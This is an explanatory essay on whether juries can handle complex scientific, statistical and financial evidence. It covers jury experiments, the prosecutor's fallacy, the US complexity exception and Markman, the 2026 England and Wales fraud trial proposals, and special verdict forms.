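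Jurors can become more sceptical of experts without becoming more sensitive to the quality of their evidence. Suppose jurors would normally believe 70% of sound experts and 50% of unsound ones. If an opposing expert reduces those figures to 50% and 30%, the jurors are more sceptical but no better at telling the experts apart. If only the second figure falls, to 30%, they have become more sensitive. Researchers have found a similar problem with experts who testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of experiments from before 1995, in which such testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies but more sensitive in only 2 of the 8 studies where sensitivity could be tested.

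More recent experiments show that rebuttal can be powerful, at least in forensic cases. In one, a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying either that the print was too poor for a definite judgment or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about error rates in fingerprint analysis in general was less effective. In another experiment, testimony about the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's expert. These results are encouraging if the original evidence was weak, but rebuttal would do harm if it worked equally well against strong evidence.

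The Levett and Kovera participants did recognise that the high-quality evidence was better, though the opposing expert didn't help them do so. People in other experiments have also noticed a difference in quality but failed to use it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports that people eligible for jury service rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but that their verdicts did not consistently follow those ratings.

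In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases with summaries of research on false memories. The research always pointed towards the suspect's possible innocence. Some summaries described about 10 participants and others about 1,000. Laypeople trusted the larger studies more. But they trusted a single original study as much as replications, which repeat an earlier study, or meta-analyses, which combine many studies. People with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than a single original study. Neither group trusted research more when the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which is meant to stop them from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. None of these features changed how guilty either group thought the suspect was.

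Wiechert and colleagues warn that this is not direct evidence about jurors, because the participants read simplified summaries alone and their answers had no consequences. It may also be hard for anyone to say how much a general finding about memory should change the probability that a particular suspect is guilty. But the results suggest that telling lay judges what makes a study good may not be enough, and that they may also need help working out what a good or bad study implies for their decision.

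Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether deliberation provides such help. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six to hear another case about PCBs and cancer. One expert relied on a sound rat study, which had a control group and gave the chemical in a realistic way. The other relied on a study that had no control group and gave the chemical less realistically. The experts had similar credentials and fees. The cross-examination covered matters such as pay and qualifications for every jury, and for half of them it also exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

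Deliberation made individual jurors more accurate only when they had heard about those flaws. In these juries, the flawed expert's average credibility on a scale from 1 to 6 fell from 4.45 to 3.52 during deliberation, while the sound expert's rose from 4.52 to 5.07, so jurors were distinguishing between the experts rather than becoming more sceptical of both. Jurors who had heard only about pay and qualifications initially rated the flawed expert as slightly more credible, and those among them who least enjoyed thinking hard appeared to become less accurate during deliberation.

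Of the 32 juries, 19 either chose the verdict that the flawed study supported or reached no verdict in the half hour allowed. The jurors were students with an average age of 19, and real jurors have much longer to talk. Still, many of the juries failed at a task that a researcher would find easy. Juries were more likely to reach the right verdict when members who already favoured the sound expert talked about things such as credentials and pay, although the researchers had made these too similar to justify preferring either expert.

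### The prosecutor's fallacy

Jurors can make a different kind of error with statistical evidence, drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct number. Suppose a burglar, one of the 100,000 people in a city, leaves a hair at the scene, and a suspect's DNA matches it. An expert testifies that the random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match, is 1%. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the suspect is 99% likely to be guilty.

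If there is no other evidence, the true probability that the hair is the suspect's is about 1 in 1,001, or 0.1%. About 1% of the 99,999 innocent people, or 1,000 people, would match by chance, and the burglar matches too, so the suspect is one of about 1,001 people who match. The fallacy is to confuse the probability that an innocent person would match (1%) with the probability that a matching person is innocent (99.9% here).

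The defence attorney's fallacy is to say that the match is worthless because 1,000 other people would also match. But the match raises the probability that the hair is the suspect's from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which matters a great deal once there is other evidence. If reliable security footage shows that the hair must have come from one of 20 people in the building, the odds on the suspect before the test are 1 to 19. Someone who left the hair is 100 times as likely to match as someone who didn't, so the match changes the odds to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

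These calculations assume that the laboratory made no mistakes, and even a certain match would only establish whose hair it was. Hans cites an experiment in which mock jurors gave a DNA match more or less weight depending on what they already believed about laboratory errors and tampering. It was reasonable for them to consider errors, since a random match probability doesn't include the chance that somebody mixed up the samples.

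How an expert expresses the number also matters. People find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than a chance of 1 in 1,000, although the two are equal. People who are less comfortable with numbers are less likely to recognise that 10 out of 100 is the same as 10%. To prevent such mistakes, Hans and two colleagues recommend that experts use tables and other visuals. For example, a table showing the 1,000 innocent people who would match makes the prosecutor's fallacy much easier to avoid. Jurors could read the table without knowing probability theory, but someone who knows it would have to prepare the table.

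### Notes, questions and notebooks

In 1993 B. Michael Dann, an Arizona trial judge, proposed changing trials to help jurors learn more. Jurors would take notes, question witnesses and hear about the relevant law at the start of the trial instead of the end. Many American trials had allowed none of this. Dann later helped test some of these changes in an experiment that used evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. A mitochondrial match is usually weaker evidence of identity than a match in DNA from the cell nucleus.

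*Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) reports an experiment with 60 juries formed from 480 people in a Delaware court's jury pool. Each jury watched a filmed armed robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about the DNA evidence. Ten juries received no special help. The researchers used the other fifty to test four aids: taking notes, asking questions, a checklist of the main questions about the DNA, and a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. DNA specialists were on call to answer the jurors' questions.

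Most of the Delaware jurors answered most of the basic questions about the DNA correctly. They said that all four aids had helped them, but in tests of comprehension, note-taking and questions produced no measurable benefit. Jurors with notebooks did understand the evidence better, and Hans reports that the checklists also helped. Note-taking and questions often help in other research, and they may not have done so here because the trial lasted only an hour and had only two experts. Heuer and Penrod, who randomly allowed or forbade note-taking and questions in real trials, found that questions were especially helpful when the evidence or law was complex. But they relied on questionnaires, and the Delaware jurors' answers show that people can feel an aid has helped when their understanding has not improved.

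The jurors took tests of their understanding before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education started with a poorer understanding and gained the most from the discussion. Jurors who worried about the dangers of science, or about contamination of the sample, understood the evidence less well, but enthusiasm for science made no difference.

Hans discusses several further reforms. Opposing experts could testify one after the other, so that jurors don't have to compare statements they heard weeks apart. Juries of twelve represent the community better and are better at finding facts than the six- or eight-member juries common in American civil trials. Requiring a unanimous verdict makes jurors discuss the evidence more thoroughly. In two experiments, members of diverse juries contributed more high-quality points than members of less diverse ones.

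Courts could also give jurors a neutral lesson before the experts testify. A small study found that a video about the patent system greatly increased viewers' knowledge of it. But some patent lawyers objected that the video presented the patent office's view of disputes and might bias jurors. A lesson on the science at issue would probably cause even more argument, because the opposing lawyers would have to agree on what was background and what was in dispute.

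### Why real trials look better than experiments

Studies of real trials mostly assess whether the final verdict was reasonable, while experiments test whether jurors understood one difficult point or gave it the right weight. Hans notes that the strength of the evidence is the best predictor of jury verdicts. If most of the evidence favours one side, a jury can misunderstand an expert and still reach the right verdict. Experimenters usually rule this out deliberately by making the case depend on the scientific evidence.

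An average over many trials can also hide poor performance in a few. Suppose judge and jury agree in 80% of ordinary trials but in only 50% of trials that depend on a hard scientific dispute. If one trial in ten depends on such a dispute, overall agreement is still 77%, and few researchers would notice a problem. Comparing simple trials with complex ones should reveal the difference, but Eisenberg and colleagues had only 13 trials that the judge considered highly complex. Similarly, when a developer reports how often lay raters are right about an AI system's answers, the average could hide poor performance on hard questions if most of the questions are easy.

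Real trials also give jurors more help. They last for days or weeks, lawyers challenge the experts, and jurors talk to each other before deciding. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, jurors could use a flaw in a study once a lawyer had pointed it out, but didn't reliably find it themselves. This suggests that the help depends partly on the lawyers. The asbestos trial that Lempert studied is consistent with this. It therefore seems reasonable to trust juries more when both sides have competent lawyers and experts, and less when one side leaves an important mistake unchallenged.

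Hans, who took part in several of these studies, concludes that misunderstanding the evidence seldom leads juries to make mistakes, even in complex cases. She limits this conclusion to misunderstandings that researchers can detect from verdicts. Researchers usually rely on the judge's opinion or a scholar's rating to detect them, and both could miss an error that only a specialist would recognise. This research is strong enough to reject the claim that juries generally cannot handle technical evidence. It is much less informative about the rare trials that worried Hand, which depend on a close dispute over method or statistics.

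### Whose science counts as correct

Edmond and Mercer (1999), in *The politics of jury competence*, fault both defenders and critics of the jury for assuming there is one correct scientific understanding and measuring competence by how much of it jurors absorb. Scientific disputes often reach court because experts disagree, and experts may simplify their work when they present it to outsiders. On this view, calling a jury incompetent can be a way of siding with the experts it didn't believe. Edmond and Mercer don't think all claims are equally valid, but they argue that deciding who should choose between competing experts is a political matter as well as a technical one.

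Edmond and Mercer discuss a paternity suit in which the jury held the actor Charlie Chaplin responsible for a child even though blood tests seemed to show that he was not the father. Critics have treated the verdict as absurd. Edmond and Mercer cite another interpretation, in which the jurors made a socially rational judgment that a wealthy man who had treated the mother like a wife should support her child. In a published reply, the legal scholar David Bernstein wrote that if this verdict was right, jury trials are "no more than popularity contests". Ian Freckelton, in another reply, put more of the blame on unreliable forensic scientists and on lawyers who fail to expose them. Edmond and Mercer responded that neither critic had dealt with cases in which the experts disagree.

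The objection is strong when researchers score jurors against one side of a live controversy, but much weaker against most of the experiments described above. Statisticians of every school reject the prosecutor's fallacy, and experts on both sides of the argument about PCBs could agree that a study is better with a control group. The Chaplin verdict also seems to combine two questions. Jurors are well placed to say what a man owes to a woman and child who have depended on him, but the blood tests were better evidence of whether he was the father.

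## The complexity exception: taking hard cases away from juries

In the late 1970s, American courts faced a few civil lawsuits so large that some judges doubted any jury could follow them. One involved seven years of a property company's accounts, and another an alleged conspiracy among about a hundred manufacturers. The judges expected each trial to last a year or more. They considered a complexity exception, a proposed rule that would let a judge alone try a civil case too complex for a jury. Research on juries is least informative about trials like these, so the judges argued mostly about the Constitution and what they believed jurors could do.

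### The right to a jury and the Ross footnote

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution says that in "suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars, "the right of trial by jury shall be preserved". Because the amendment preserves an existing right, courts ask whether an English court would have used a jury for a similar claim in 1791, when the amendment took effect. England then had courts of law, which used juries and mostly awarded money, and separate courts of equity, where a judge sat without a jury and could order people to do things, such as hand over property. Equity courts took cases where a court of law could not give an adequate remedy. Today an American who sues for damages usually has a right to a jury, and one who asks only for an injunction usually does not.

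Since 1938 the same federal judges have handled both kinds of claim, so they need a way to sort them. In Ross v. Bernhard (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that shareholders suing on behalf of their company could have a jury on any claim for which the company itself could have had one. In a footnote, the Court listed three factors for deciding whether an issue is "legal", and therefore suitable for a jury: the custom before law and equity merged, the remedy sought, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court did not explain the last factor or rely on it to decide the case. Read literally, though, that factor seemed to let a judge refuse a jury because the issues were too hard.

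By late 1979, six federal trial courts had ruled on whether a case's complexity could override the right to a jury, and four had removed the jury, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re U. S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), which decided an appeal from one of those rulings.

| Case | Subject | Trial court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Boise Cascade (1976) | Accounting and securities | Jury removed |
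| U.S. Financial (1977) | Collapse of a property company | Jury removed |
| Radial Lip (1977) | Patents and trademarks | Jury kept |
| Bernstein (1978) | Songwriters' claims under competition law | Jury removed |
| ILC Peripherals (1978) | Competition in computer equipment | Jury removed from any retrial |
| Japanese Electronic Products (1979) | Prices of imported televisions | Jury kept |

U.S. Financial's reported assets grew from $338,795 in 1962 to more than $310 million in 1971, and the company collapsed soon afterwards. Investors sued its managers, accountants, lawyers and bankers. The trial judge removed the jury, although neither side had asked him to. He reasoned that a jury unable to understand a case cannot give a fair verdict, so a court of law could offer no adequate remedy, and that cases without such a remedy belong to equity, which needs no jury.

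This reasoning is weak in its use of the word "remedy", which normally refers to what the winner receives. These investors wanted money, which a jury can award. The judge's objection was to the people who would decide whether to award it. Some history supported him, since equity courts had taken disputes over complicated accounts. But the Supreme Court said in 1962 that such disputes would rarely justify removing a jury, because a judge can appoint a special master, a neutral assistant, to help jurors with the figures.

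In ILC Peripherals v. IBM, by contrast, the judge had already seen a jury fail to agree after a five-month trial. He asked the foreman whether juries should decide such cases, and the foreman replied that they could if the court found jurors who were computer technicians, lawyers and economists. The judge entered a directed verdict for IBM, meaning that he thought the evidence could reasonably support only one side, and ordered that any retrial take place without a jury. An appeals court upheld the directed verdict in 1980, so there was no retrial.

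This was better evidence than the other judges had, but it is ambiguous. If the trial evidence could support only IBM, the jurors who refused to find for IBM had missed something important. But juries sometimes deadlock in simple cases too, and the judge corrected the result without a complexity exception.

### The appeals courts disagree

In the U.S. Financial case, the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court that sets rules for trial courts in California and other western states, refused to recognise the exception. It called the trial judge's practical concerns persuasive but held that they could not override a constitutional right. It doubted that the Supreme Court would have abandoned almost two centuries of historical interpretation in a footnote. It also refused to assume that one judge is brighter than a group of jurors working together, and noted that lawyers must make the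 evidence intelligible to whoever decides the case.

The Supreme Court later read its own footnote narrowly in Granfinanciera v. Nordberg (1989), saying that the reference to juries' abilities concerned whether Congress had properly given a type of dispute to an agency or specialised court. That interpretation gives little help to a judge who wants to take an ordinary lawsuit away from a jury because it is complicated.

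In 1980 the Third Circuit, in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation*, accepted an exception on different grounds, relying on the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government may not take a person's property without due process of law. A court that enforces a verdict from jurors who did not understand the case takes the loser's money arbitrarily. *The Right to Jury Trial in Complex Litigation*, a commentary on the decision, quotes the court's test, which is whether a jury can "perform its task of rational decisionmaking with a reasonable understanding of the evidence" and of the legal rules. If it cannot, the right to due process outweighs the right to a jury. Eighteen years after the decision, Brewer proposed a similar norm, intellectual due process.

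The Third Circuit intended the exception to be rare, and it sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether a jury could cope. The following year, in Cotten v. Witco Chemical Corporation, the Fifth Circuit restored a jury that a trial judge had removed. It found the case simple enough for jurors and so did not decide whether an exception existed. The Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement, and judges have rarely used the exception since.

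### When the parts of a case cannot be separated

The Third Circuit's case began when two American manufacturers, National Union Electric and Zenith, sued Japanese television makers and others. They alleged that the defendants had conspired for more than twenty years to destroy the American industry by selling at artificially low prices. Judge Edward Becker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described the size of the case in *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co.* (1979). The case had 24 defendants and close to 100 alleged co-conspirators. The parties had made more than 20 million documents available for inspection, many of which needed translating from Japanese, and Becker expected the trial to last about a year.

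The Third Circuit told trial judges to consider three factors when deciding whether a case was beyond a jury:

- The overall size of the case, judged by how long the trial would last, how much evidence the jury would hear and how many issues it would have to consider one by one.
- The conceptual difficulty of the law and the facts, which the amount of expert testimony and the length of the jury's instructions may indicate.
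- The difficulty of separating distinct parts of the case, which depends on how many disputed issues concern the same transaction or piece of evidence.

A judge can often divide a case that is merely large among several juries. If 300 passengers sue after a train crash, one jury can decide why the train crashed and others can decide how badly each passenger was hurt. If a case depends on a single difficult question, such as how steel cracks, the judge can give experts several days to explain it to the jurors. Neither approach works well when the same evidence bears on many disputed issues at once.

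Suppose a Japanese manufacturer's invoice records the sale of 1,000 televisions to an American retail chain. Jurors might need it to decide whether the manufacturer charged less in America than in Japan, whether it favoured one American buyer over another, and whether it agreed prices with competitors. Each claim has its own legal test, and the judge might allow the invoice as evidence against some defendants and not others. The two lawsuits also covered different products and periods. National Union Electric complained about televisions from 1966 to 1970, and Zenith about televisions, radios and stereos from 1968 to 1977.

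Jurors have more work when each document bears on several issues. In a hypothetical case with 200 documents that each bear on one issue, jurors need to make 200 judgments about what a document proves, and they can sort the documents by issue and finish one pile before starting the next. If each document bears on five issues, they need to make 1,000 judgments and can't put any pile away. Misreading one document could also lead them to get five answers wrong.

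Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, difficulty in separating the parts of a case is a ground for taking it from a jury. The case contains smaller questions, but jurors can't answer one of them without keeping much of the rest of the case in mind. The questions remain connected when a judge decides the case alone. The judge has to work through the same invoices, but can take longer over them and return to an earlier answer when later evidence casts doubt on it.

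It can also be hard to tell how far a case can be divided. Becker asked each side to draft the questions it thought a jury would have to answer. The defendants, who wanted the jury removed, drafted a question with 23 parts and proposed asking it about each defendant's dealings with each of the 108 other companies. They estimated that on the conspiracy claims alone, the jury might face over 15,000 questions for each product market. The plaintiffs, who wanted a jury, proposed a single question asking whether they had proved that the individual defendants took part in an unlawful conspiracy.

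The plaintiffs counted 2,316 possible pairs of companies that included at least one defendant. These were the 276 pairs among the 24 defendants and the 24 × 85 = 2,040 pairs of a defendant and one of the 85 outsiders. But people can join a conspiracy without dealing directly with every other member. If the plaintiffs were alleging a single conspiracy, the jury could have decided first whether it existed and then whether each of the 24 defendants joined it. That would be 25 questions, though some would be very hard. Becker doubted both sides' accounts of the case and thought its real complexity was somewhere between them. He did not have to say where, because he held that the plaintiffs had a right to a jury however complex the case was.

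### How the television case ended

The case never went to trial, so nobody found out whether a jury could have understood it. In 1981 Becker gave the defendants summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence is too weak to need a trial. In 1983 the Third Circuit reversed that ruling for most of the defendants, in a decision again titled *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation*. In 1986 the Supreme Court disagreed with the Third Circuit by five votes to four and sent the case back. That December the Third Circuit upheld summary judgment for the defendants in its last ruling, which had the same title.

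The Supreme Court's majority asked whether the alleged conspiracy made economic sense. The defendants would have had to lose money for years in the hope of gaining a monopoly and raising prices later. After two decades they had no monopoly, and American companies still had the largest market shares. The majority therefore required stronger evidence of a conspiracy than the plaintiffs had produced. The four dissenting judges thought that the plaintiffs' expert had provided enough evidence for the case to go to a jury, and that the majority was deciding a factual question itself.

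The defendants' count of 15,000 required answers was a poor guide to what would decide the case, which ended on a much smaller group of questions about motive and plausibility. That doesn't show the case was easy, since judges spent years on the record and divided five to four.

### The argument for an exception

The argument for a complexity exception depends on four claims: that jurors cannot rationally decide some cases, that a judge would decide them better, that accuracy matters more than lay participation, and that courts can identify such cases in advance. Removing a jury is hard to justify if any of these claims is false.

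A few cases are plausibly beyond most juries. The IBM foreman thought his was, and long trials may make the problem worse by limiting who can serve. The trial judge in U.S. Financial expected a two-year trial, which few people with jobs could sit through, so a court might lose the jurors with experience of business or accounts. But most of the judges who removed juries inferred from the number of documents, parties and legal theories that jurors would struggle with the evidence. They had not seen it happen. In studies of real trials, juries have mostly done better than that inference would suggest, though few of those trials were as complicated.

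A judge has some clear advantages over a jury, including being able to read documents before the trial, reread testimony and spend months on a decision. Before the television trial began, Becker was spending at least three full days a month in conferences with the lawyers. In a federal civil trial without a jury, the judge must also give findings of fact, so an appeals court can see which step was wrong. A jury that returns a general verdict states only who wins and doesn't explain why.

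Most of these advantages come from the conditions in which judges work, and aids such as juror notebooks can give jurors some of the same help. A judge may not know accounting or economics, and a judge deciding alone has nobody to point out their blind spots. The argument for judges is therefore strongest when a case is difficult because of the amount of material or the law, and weaker when it involves a science the judge never studied.

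Whether accuracy should outweigh lay participation is a question of value. Juries let citizens share in public decisions and bring community standards to questions such as whether a company behaved reasonably. The Third Circuit answered that a jury can't do this properly if it doesn't understand how the law applies to the facts, because its departures from the law would then be arbitrary. Loo (1981) went further in *A Rationale for an Exception to the Seventh Amendment Right*, arguing that exceptions are consistent with the right to a jury because they exist to protect due process.

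This is persuasive if the jury would otherwise be guessing. But courts have other protections against an irrational verdict. A judge can refuse to send a weak case to a jury, as Becker did, overrule jurors when no reasonable jury could have found as they did, or order a new trial. These powers leave the jury in place unless something goes wrong. They don't help when the evidence is closely balanced and the jurors misunderstand it, because either verdict would look reasonable.

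Recognising in advance which cases are too complex for a jury may be the hardest part. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 civil cases are too complex, and that judges classify 90% of each kind correctly. They would remove the jury from 9 of those 10 cases, but also from 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 removals, about one in twelve, would be justified. Judges would do much better if they considered the exception only for a few enormous cases, many of which were too complex for a jury. This supports the Third Circuit's decision to keep the exception narrow. A developer who tries to predict which AI answers need a specialist's check has the same problem if such answers are rare.

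The parties also have reasons to mislead the judge. A defendant who expects jurors to be unsympathetic will emphasise every complication, as the television makers did, while the plaintiff will describe the case as simple. Cases can also change before trial. In U.S. Financial, investors had brought twenty lawsuits, but only six were active by the time of the appeal, and the side that wanted a jury said these amounted to three. The other side replied that the jury would still have to work through the same accounts.

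### Taking away one question instead of the whole case

*Juries in Complex Intellectual Property Cases* (1994) describes how the argument over complexity spread to patents and other technical subjects. Two years later, the Supreme Court took a more limited approach to patents in *Markman v. Westview Instruments*, giving one question to judges and leaving others with juries.

A patent ends with numbered claims that define what the inventor owns. To decide whether a competitor has copied the invention, someone must determine what the claims mean and then whether the competitor's product fits them. Herbert Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's, and his claims referred to keeping track of "inventory". A competitor, Westview, had a system that kept records of invoices and money owed but did not track the clothes. The jury found that Westview had infringed the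 patent, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he read "inventory" as including the clothes.

The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the judge should decide what a patent claim means. It found no clear answer in the practice of 1791, so it also considered whether judges or juries were better suited to the question. Judges interpret documents all the time, and most jurors have no training in it. The Court added that a patent binds everybody, so it would be confusing if different juries gave the same words different meanings. Once the judge has said what the claims mean, the jury still decides whether a product infringes the patent.

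This approach assigns questions by type, so a court doesn't need to predict whether a case will be too complex. The judge interprets the claims in every patent case, including easy ones, and the jury decides the remaining questions. The Court's argument doesn't depend entirely on jurors being incapable, because its concern about consistent meanings would apply even if every juror were an engineer.

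Judges also make mistakes on the questions taken from juries. Kimberly Moore, a law professor who later became a judge on the appeals court for patents, found in 2001 that this court had rejected the trial judge's interpretation in about a third of the cases appealed to it. People mostly appeal rulings they think are doubtful, so the share of all interpretations that were wrong was probably lower. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that giving a question to a judge ensures a correct answer.

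Taking one issue from the jury works only if someone can answer it separately. A judge can usually work out what a patent claim means before the jury decides what a rival's product does. In the television case, giving a judge only the question of whether prices were unfairly low would have been much harder, because jurors would have needed the same sales records to decide whether there was a conspiracy. Even when an issue can be separated, the judge's answer can leave the jury with little to do. Once the judge in Markman had decided that "inventory" included clothes, Westview's system plainly did not infringe.

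### Complex fraud in England and Wales

England and Wales have no equivalent of the Seventh Amendment, so Parliament can restrict jury trials by passing an ordinary law. In 1986 a committee chaired by Lord Roskill recommended trying complex fraud before a judge and two lay members with relevant expertise. In 2003 Parliament passed a provision that would have allowed some serious fraud trials without a jury, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

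The current proposal is part of the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026 after a review of the criminal courts by Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge. The Ministry of Justice's summary, *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), lists two kinds of trial by judge alone, one for many offences likely to bring a prison sentence of three years or less and one for "suitably technical and lengthy" fraud and financial cases. According to JUSTICE, a legal reform charity that opposes restrictions on jury trial, Leveson had recommended a judge sitting with two magistrates for cases likely to bring the shorter sentences, and a judge alone for certain serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud.

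On 4 October 2026 the government dropped the plan for cases with shorter sentences but kept the one for fraud cases. Lithgow (2026), in *Controversial plan to curb jury trials scrapped*, describes this as Andy Burnham's government reversing a policy of Keir Starmer's government. In *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), the Ministry of Justice said the justice secretary had changed course because of the strength of feeling against more trials by judge alone. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, and almost a third had been waiting a year or more.

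The government says it is keeping the fraud plan because trials lasting months place personal and financial burdens on jurors. A minister had made the same point in April to the committee examining the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2026). With this argument, the government avoids claiming that jurors can't understand fraud, which would be harder to defend. In 2005 a fraud trial about an extension to London's Jubilee underground line collapsed after almost two years. The researcher Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors and found that they had understood the evidence well, but that their long absence had caused problems at work.

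The burden on jurors can't be the whole reason, because a long murder trial is also a burden and would still have a jury. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told the committee that murder and sexual offences were excluded because jury trial for them was in the public interest. The government must therefore also believe that lay participation matters less in fraud. Law360's *'No Principled Reason' To Ditch Jury Trials, Lawyers Say* reports that objection from lawyers who handle financial crime. In *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?*, Belton (2026) considers delay more important than whether judges understand financial evidence better, and asks whether replacing juries would meaningfully reduce delay.

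The committee disagreed most sharply over how much of a case the judge should take. In the debate of 21 April (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 4*, 2026), Kieran Mullan, the Conservative spokesman, objected that a single charge from the government's list of financial offences could remove the jury from every other charge tried with it. He gave the example of someone accused of both insider dealing and a serious assault. He proposed limiting judge-only trials to cases in which every charge was on the list. Sackman replied that prosecutors often bring related charges, such as handling stolen goods, alongside a large fraud, and that these help to show what happened. She wanted judges to consider the case as a whole instead of applying "an artificial count-by-count test". The committee rejected Mullan's amendment by nine votes to six.

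Sackman's reply is strong when the charges depend on the same evidence, because separate trials would repeat much of the work and might produce inconsistent verdicts. It is a weaker reason for having the judge try an assault charge that has little to do with the money, although she said the judge in her example would first have found the charges clearly related and properly joined.

Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP and former prosecutor, told the same committee that in her years of criminal practice she had never seen a jury that looked unable to follow a case. She argued that prosecutors have to explain bank records to a judge in the same way as to a jury, and that confusion usually means they have explained them badly. But a lawyer can't easily tell from jurors' faces whether they have understood. Another MP cited the view of Geoffrey Rivlin, a retired judge, that juries impose discipline on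 the lawyers in a long trial. Rivlin also thought that twelve jurors were much better placed than one judge to decide whether someone had been dishonest.

If Rivlin is right, it might make sense to divide a fraud case as Markman divided patent cases. A judge or a neutral accountant could trace the money, and a jury could decide whether the defendant had acted dishonestly. This would spare jurors some of the financial evidence and leave them the question they are best placed to answer. It would work if everyone accepted the accounts and disagreed only about motive, but less well if the defendant claimed to have misunderstood the accounts, because jurors would then have to study them to decide whether to believe him.

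The bill, which is not yet law, would instead let a judge take the whole case. UK Parliament's page on the *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) shows that the House of Commons gave it a third reading on 13 October and the House of Lords considered it at report stage on 1 December. The Lords had not held a third reading by 5 December.

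## Special verdicts: asking the jury separate questions

A judge who doubts that jurors can manage a difficult case can keep the jury but ask it to answer several narrower questions in writing. The judge then works out the result from the answers. This spares the jurors from applying complicated law to the facts in one step, but the court may reach a result they would have rejected.

### Who draws the conclusion

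Federal civil courts use three forms of verdict, which differ in who applies the law to the facts. Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the two forms that ask the jury written questions.

| Form | What the jury returns | Who decides which side wins |
|---|---|---|
| General verdict | One answer on who wins, often with a sum of money | The jury |
| Special verdict, Rule 49(a) | Answers to separate questions of fact | The judge, who applies the law to the answers |
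| General verdict with written questions, Rule 49(b) | Answers to questions and an answer on who wins | The jury, though the judge compares its verdict with its answers |

Suppose two drivers were both partly to blame for a crash, and one sues the other in a state that reduces her award by her share of the fault. Schaffer (1981), in *Informing the Jury of the Legal Effect of Special Verdict Answers*, points out that a general verdict of $20,000 would reveal little about how the jurors reached it. They might have put her losses at $25,000 and her share of the fault at 20%, or her losses at $50,000 and her share at 60%. With a special verdict, the jurors write down both figures and the judge calculates the award.

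When jurors give both a general verdict and written answers, the two may conflict. The judge can then follow the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge must either send the jury back or order a new trial. A special verdict can also leave out a necessary question. If neither side asks for that question before the jury retires, both lose the right to have the jury answer it, and the judge may decide the point.

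Criminal courts almost never use a special verdict in the Rule 49 sense, because defendants have a constitutional right to have a jury decide their guilt. Courts sometimes add written questions to a general verdict, which some writers also call a special verdict. *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"* (Nepveu, 2003) describes the most influential warning against such questions, United States v. Spock. Five men were tried for conspiring to encourage resistance to the military draft. The trial judge gave the jury ten questions, and the jury convicted four of the men. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1969, objecting that a series of questions can lead a reluctant juror step by step to a guilty verdict. It wrote that a jury must be free to look at "more than logic".

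Many judges want to preserve nullification, the jury's power to acquit someone whom the law would convict. Supreme Court Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas had a similar concern about civil cases, and opposed Rule 49 because they thought it moved power from juries to judges.

### The case for separate questions

Jurors remember facts better than law. Nepveu cites research in which mock jurors often recalled about 75% of the facts correctly but only about half of the judge's instructions. Discussion tended to correct their factual mistakes but reinforce their mistakes about the law. A special verdict suits these abilities because jurors report what happened and the judge applies the law. The questions also remind jurors of every requirement, including any they might skip if they just discussed who should win.

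Separate answers make a verdict easier to review. If an appeals court finds that the judge explained one legal requirement wrongly, it may need to order a new trial on only the affected question. After a general verdict, nobody can tell whether the mistake mattered, so the parties may have to repeat the whole trial. Iuliano (2014), in *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, quotes a judge who used a special verdict in SCM v. Xerox partly for this reason and partly because the jurors had so much complicated evidence to consider.

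Supporters also hope that separate questions will reduce bias. Sood argues in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* (2021) that a general verdict can conceal both prejudice and misunderstanding. For example, a juror who distrusts a defendant can vote "guilty" without ever deciding whether the prosecution proved intent. A question about intent would at least make the juror consider it, though a prejudiced juror could still answer "yes".

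Jurors seem to like written questions. In Heuer and Penrod's field study, those who used a special verdict form reported feeling better informed and more confident that they had followed the judge's instructions. But jurors' impressions can be misleading, as the Delaware experiment showed.

Some European countries ask juries to explain their answers. In Spain, nine jurors vote on a series of yes-or-no questions, then vote on guilt, and finally write down why they found each fact proved or unproved. *Reasoned Verdicts* (Burd and Hans, 2018) reports that a judge reviews these explanations and that some judges accept much less detail than others. One Spanish jury gave "witnesses" as its reason for an acquittal. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Belgium in a case where the jury had given no reasons and the judge's questions had been vague. The court's Grand Chamber upheld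 the ruling in 2010, but added that a jury need not give reasons if the defendant has other protections.

### A form with four questions

In *Diverging Decisions?*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) tested verdict forms with a case about defamation (damaging someone's reputation with a false statement). A woman had worked for two years as a maid when her employer implied she had stolen an expensive piece of jewellery. The jewellery later turned up in his house. When she applied for a job at a country club, he told the manager about the alleged theft and said her behaviour had been suspicious. She sued, saying his reference had made her unemployable.

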